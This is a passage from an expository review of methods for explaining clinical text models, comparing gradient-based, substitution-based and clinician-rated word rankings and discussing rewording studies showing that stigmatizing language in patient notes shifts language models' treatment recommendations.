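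Mu and Chen compared their models with GPT-4, an older closed model that answered the same mortality question without any special training. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.324, practically equal to the 0.323 achieved by the best of their own models at the standard threshold. They could list the features behind each of their own models' predictions, but they had only the answers from GPT-4.

Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, but a company could compute them for its own model and supply them with each answer. Hospitals that train their own models can compute gradients themselves, although outsiders may still be unable to check the resulting rankings without access to the patients' notes. If a model is closed and its owner doesn't supply gradients, users can only delete or replace words and ask again, which requires one query for each change.

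The four models trained on Swedish side-effect reports were about equally accurate but ranked words quite differently. A gradient ranking computed on an open model may therefore describe little beyond that model, even if a closed model gives similar answers.

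## Word rankings compared with substitution and with clinicians

Anyone who can run a model can rank a vocabulary by replacing words and recording how the output changes, even if the model has no usable gradient. Cao and colleagues did this for two readmission models, BioClinicalBERT and a set of boosted decision trees, and compared both rankings with the judgement of three clinicians. They did not compute gradients, but they published the rank of every word in the comparison, so a researcher could test a gradient ranking on the same list.

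### The sensitivity score

To score a word, Cao and colleagues take the notes that contain it, replace its first occurrence in each, and measure how far the predicted probability of readmission moves. They repeat this with 15 *filters*, which are rules for choosing the replacement:

- Five filters insert a random entry from BioClinicalBERT's vocabulary.
- Five insert one of the five most frequent tokens in the notes that contain the word.
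- Five insert one of the five words that BioClinicalBERT, before fine-tuning, predicts as most likely in that position.

The score of a word $u$ is the average absolute change:

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{|X_u|}\sum_{x \in X_u}\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\big|\,p(x) - p(x_k)\,\big|$$

Here $X_u$ is the set of notes that contain $u$, and $x_k$ is the note $x$ after filter $k$ replaces the first occurrence of $u$. For BioClinicalBERT, "hypoglycemia" scored 0.0258, so replacing its first mention changed the predicted risk by 2.6 percentage points on average. "Patient" scored 0.0051 and "vaccination" 0.0015. Like a gradient norm, the score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the predicted risk.

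The choice of filter affects what the score means. Replacing "stroke" with "the" is close to deleting it. A word that is likely in context keeps the sentence readable, but it may be another serious diagnosis, so the predicted risk hardly changes and "stroke" looks unimportant. A random word also has its own effect on the prediction, so part of the score for "patient" comes from the word that replaced it. Averaging over all 15 filters mixes these effects.

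### Replacing every occurrence favours frequent words

Cao and colleagues first replaced every occurrence of a word, and frequent words ranked as the most sensitive. The correlation between a word's rank (1 for the most sensitive) and its frequency was −0.60 for BioClinicalBERT and −0.62 for the trees. "Mg" occurs 58,910 times in the test notes, about seven times per note, and BioClinicalBERT ranked it second of 13 words, above "deceased" and "heparin". Cao and colleagues attribute the bias to the size of the edit. In a linear model of word counts, replacing a word that occurs seven times changes the input seven times as much as replacing a word that occurs once.

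Gradients give a matching pair of scores. Let $\delta$ be the new word's embedding minus the old one's. Replacing every copy of a word changes the logit by roughly $G_v \cdot \delta$, where $G_v$ is the gradient for the word's row of the embedding table, summed over all copies. Replacing only the first copy changes it by roughly $g_i \cdot \delta$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at that position.

When only the first occurrence of a word was replaced, "mg" ranked 42nd of 49 words. "Father", which most notes probably mention once, kept nearly the same score (0.0075 instead of 0.0078). But replacing only one occurrence misses evidence that appears more than once in a note. "Diabetes" ranked only 39th for BioClinicalBERT, perhaps because the rest of the note usually mentions it again or lists insulin. The first mention may also be atypical, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

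### Agreement with three clinicians

Cao and colleagues chose the 49 words by hand with professional advice, and they range from "chemotherapy" and "dementia" to "mother" and "tablet". Three clinicians scored each word from 1 to 5 for its importance to readmission, and the researchers combined the results into one ranking. The clinicians' ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.5754 with BioClinicalBERT's ranking and 0.1259 with the trees' ranking.

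The trees nevertheless predicted slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.7150 against 0.6995. Their inputs were *tf-idf* values, which are higher for words that occur often in a note and lower for words that occur in many notes. The correlation between the two models' word rankings, calculated from the published ranks, is only 0.33, so two models can be about equally accurate and still respond to quite different words.

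| Word | Clinicians | BioClinicalBERT | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| overdose | 3 (tied) | 1 | 2 |
| dementia | 3 (tied) | 2 | 16 |
| pancreatic | 6 (tied) | 4 | 35 |
| expired | 16 (tied) | 21 | 1 |
| allergies | 32 (tied) | 12 | 46 |
| increase | 32 (tied) | 48 | 4 |

The gap between 0.5754 and 0.1259 is too large to dismiss as luck in the choice of words. A standard test for two correlations that share a ranking gives a p-value of about 0.003, although the test assumes a random sample and these words were hand-picked. BioClinicalBERT also does more than separate diseases from filler, since its ranking correlates with the clinicians' at 0.55 among the 25 words they rated highest. The correlation falls to 0.16 among the other 24.

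Cao and colleagues suspect that the trees rely on spurious features, because words such as "increase" and "prescribed" rank high for the trees and low for the clinicians. But the trees also rank "expired" first, while the clinicians, who rated words without seeing any notes, rank it 16th, and that word is a legitimate predictor. In a discharge summary it usually means that the patient died, and a dead patient can't be readmitted, so a good readmission model should respond strongly to it unless the researchers removed such patients, which they don't mention doing. Cao and colleagues do allow that a model may differ from clinicians because it uses information they overlooked.

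Near-ties among the scores may also help explain the trees' low correlation. "Arthritis" and "mother", ranked 30th and 31st, both score 0.000248, so replacing either word changes the predicted risk by about 0.02 percentage points. When scores are this close, their order depends on which replacements happened to be chosen, and a partly random order pulls any correlation towards zero.

BioClinicalBERT's higher figure could be partly an artefact too. Its tokenizer splits many disease names into several pieces, so replacing "hypoglycemia" alters more of the input than replacing "mg". Clinicians also tend to rate long technical terms highly. Correlating the scores with the number of pieces in each word would show how much this matters.

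The human ranking is rough. Ten of the 49 words share last place, and Cao and colleagues do not report how well the three clinicians agreed. If the clinicians disagreed a lot, even an ideal model could not reach a high correlation with their average.

### A second hospital

Cao and colleagues tested whether agreement with clinicians is associated with robustness by running both models, without retraining, on 45,120 examples from NYU Langone Health. BioClinicalBERT's AUROC fell by 0.0665 to 0.633, and the tree-based model's fell by 0.11 to 0.605. The researchers call this partial support for their score.

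The comparison is weak support because it covers only two models. By chance alone, the model closer to the clinicians would lose less performance half the time. A simpler explanation is also available: word counts depend heavily on a hospital's templates and abbreviations, so a model built on them could perform poorly at another hospital regardless of what the clinicians thought of its vocabulary. Repeating the test with 20 or 30 models of different kinds would be much more informative.

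### Ranking the same words by gradient

A gradient version of the experiment could use the same fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, the same notes and the same 49 words. The simplest score is the average gradient norm at each word's first occurrence. A closer match to substitution also takes the replacement into account. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) does this for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It multiplies the gradient at a token by the difference between that token's embedding and a reference embedding, which estimates the effect of swapping one for the other. With the 15 replacements in place of the single reference, the estimate becomes

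$$\hat{S}(u) = \frac{1}{|X_u|}\sum_{x \in X_u}\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\big|\,\nabla p \cdot (t_k - t_u)\,\big|$$

where $\nabla p$ is the gradient of the probability at the first occurrence of $u$, and $t_k$ and $t_u$ are the token vectors of the replacement and the original. The gradient has to be that of the probability, because Cao and colleagues measured changes in probability. The formula covers only swaps of one token for another. For a word made of several pieces, the researcher would need replacements with the same number of pieces.

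Computing both gradient scores would separate two kinds of error. If $\hat{S}$ ranks the words much as $S$ does but the norm doesn't, the linear estimate is accurate enough to rank the words, and the norm fails because it ignores the direction in which the embedding moves. If $\hat{S}$ also fails, the swaps are too large for a linear estimate.

The clinicians' ranking should come second, since it can't show which words the model uses. Nor can a gradient ranking inherit the figure of 0.5754. Suppose that it correlated with the substitution ranking at 0.8, which would be a good result. Its correlation with the clinicians could then lie anywhere between

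$$0.8 \times 0.5754 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.5754^2)}$$

or from about −0.03 to 0.95.

How closely the two methods agree on medical text is uncertain. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) applied five explanation methods to a model that sorts abstracts by type of disease. It compared each method's 20 highest-scoring tokens using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number that appear on either. Gradient × input and masking one token at a time had an average index of 0.29, or about nine shared tokens out of 20. In a text of 200 tokens, two random lists would share about two.

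Methods that alter the text agreed with one another about as little, so low agreement is not specific to gradients. SHAP and LIME averaged 0.31, SHAP and masking 0.25, and LIME and masking 0.23. These averages come from only five abstracts, one per category. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues chose them because the model classified them correctly and their vocabulary was unambiguous. The team did not test the gradient norm.

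### What each method costs

Substitution needs a forward pass for every altered note. If a note contains 20 of the 49 words, 15 filters produce 300 altered versions, which take 301 passes with the original. Scoring every word in a note with 200 distinct words takes 3,001 passes. At that rate, the roughly 7,900 notes in the test set would take nearly 24 million. Cao and colleagues list the amount of computation as their method's main limitation and suggest sampling the notes and filters. With 200 notes per word, the 49 words would need at most about 150,000 passes.

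A gradient ranking takes one forward and one backward pass per note, however many words the note contains. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports timings for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters which imply that a backward pass takes very roughly four times as long as a forward pass. On that basis, computing gradients for one note takes about as long as five forward passes. Substitution would take 60 times as long as computing gradients for 20 target words and 600 times as long for 200.

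The same gradient can estimate the effect of untested replacements. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding table gives an estimate for each of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens at that position, with no further passes through the model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether scores that need little compute predict the effect of removing text. They asked three generative models to summarise articles and answer questions, then removed parts of the context and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. Their method learns from many removals how much weight to give each attention mechanism. It consistently predicted the effects better than the L1 gradient norm, and once trained it ran faster than a single forward pass.

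The comparison somewhat favours their method, because it was trained on the same kind of measurement used to test it, while the gradient norm had no such training. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes for each model, which is a lot for one patient's note but little for a hospital that wants to rank a vocabulary over its whole archive. Nobody appears to have tried the method on clinical notes.

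### A radiologist reviews the word lists

Researchers more often check a ranking by talking to clinicians. Talebi, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models for neuroradiology protocol*, fine-tuned four BERT-type models on about 88,000 doctors' orders for brain and head scans at one American centre. The models assigned each order one of ten *protocols*, or sets of images to take, which a radiologist normally does after reading the order. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.92.

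They scored words by integrated gradients, averaged each word's score over all the orders for a protocol, and dropped words found in fewer than three orders. An earlier version of the study, Talebi, Tong and Mofrad's *Exploring the Performance and Explainability of BERT for Medical Image Protocol Assignment* (2023), adds that the scores kept their signs and that each word took the score of its piece with the largest absolute value. One radiologist then rated each word 1 for a strong influence on the choice of protocol, 0.5 for a slight influence and 0 for none.

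For the seizure protocol, the model and the radiologist both gave high scores to "seizure", "epilepsy" and "visualase", a laser treatment. The radiologist also scored "hippocampus" and "temporal lobe" highly, but the model scored them low. For stroke, the model missed "cva", a common abbreviation for the condition. For brain tumours, it gave high scores to "rule" and "date", which Talebi and colleagues attribute to bias. "Rule" may well come from "rule out", a phrase that introduces the suspected diagnosis.

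The model may still have anatomical knowledge despite the missing words. It has to choose one of ten protocols, and if an order already contains "seizure", "hippocampus" may not help it choose. A radiologist asked about "hippocampus" thinks of everything the word implies for a scan.

A separate test in the study bears on faithfulness. Removing the highest-scoring words lowered BERT's F1 from 0.89 to 0.62, while removing the lowest-scoring words lowered it only to 0.86, so the scores for individual orders identified words that BERT's performance depended on. Talebi and colleagues did not remove random words for comparison, and they tested the scores within each order, not the averaged lists that the radiologist reviewed. The radiologist's ratings measure only plausibility, because the same lists would have received the same ratings if they had come from a different model or a textbook.

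### What clinical workers prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinical workers, about four fifths of them nurses, to compare four kinds of explanation. A BERT-type model had predicted from MIMIC-III admission notes whether patients would die in hospital. Participants saw words highlighted by LIME, words highlighted by attention weight, records of similar patients, and short reasons written by GPT-4, but no explanations from a gradient method.

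Fifteen participants ranked the written reasons first, and 12 ranked LIME first. None ranked attention first, and 21 complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome. Some objected to highlights on "of" and "with". Gradient rankings of unfiltered notes would probably draw the same complaint, since they also tend to include function words and headings.

GPT-4's explanations were the most popular, though they had the weakest connection to the model. GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome, then wrote three reasons for the prediction and three against. It had no access to the workings of the model that made the prediction, so it would have written much the same about any other model with the same answer. Of the 32 participants, 18 agreed that GPT-4's reasons increased their confidence, compared with 12 for LIME. Hou and Wang had checked the examples beforehand to exclude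 obviously wrong or irrelevant ones.

The survey can help anyone designing a hospital display, because it shows what busy staff can read and what annoys them. Like the radiologist's ratings, it measures how plausible and useful an explanation seems, not whether it is faithful to the model.

### Rewording notes for models without accessible gradients

Controlled rewording directly tests how wording influences a model, and it needs only the model's answers. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it in *Artificial Intolerance* on nine leading models released between April 2025 and March 2026, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clinical experts wrote four neutral patient notes, one each for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. For each note they prepared 21 stigmatizing edits, of which seven cast doubt on the patient, seven assigned blame and seven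 were derogatory. In one edit, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" becomes one who is "insisting" on it.

For each condition, the researchers compared the neutral note with 14 versions containing between one and 21 edits. They ran all 15 notes with 128 combinations of name, age, race and other details, for a total of 1,920 queries per model and condition. The model chose among four treatments, which scored 0, 50, 50 and 100 points according to how much they offered the patient. For sickle cell pain, the choices ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a high dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid.

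All nine models tended to favor less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single edit produced a significant shift, and more edits produced larger ones. Expressions of doubt had the greatest effect on treatment. Changing the patient's race, gender or age had far less effect than changing the wording. Asking the models to reason at length reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having them first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

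A gradient on the neutral note could not have revealed this, even for the open models, because words such as "insisting" aren't in that note. The edits also replace whole phrases, and their effects build up over several sentences, whereas a vocabulary ranking scores each word separately. Rewording also shows the direction of the effect and measures it on the treatment decision itself. Masking single words, as Liu and colleagues did with "combative", is closer to what a gradient estimates.

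Huang and colleagues state that the edits changed only the subjective framing and left measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results identical. The measurements do match, but some edits change other facts. In the sickle cell note, a patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" becomes one who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A careful doctor might prescribe differently because of that change in the patient's history. The experiment therefore shows that the edits change decisions, but it does not show that tone alone would change them.

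The 128 variants also share the same clinical story, so the results cover only four patients, each described in many ways. Testing each of the 21 edits by itself would separate the effects of changes in tone from those of changes in fact. With all 128 variants, this would take 2,688 queries per model and condition.
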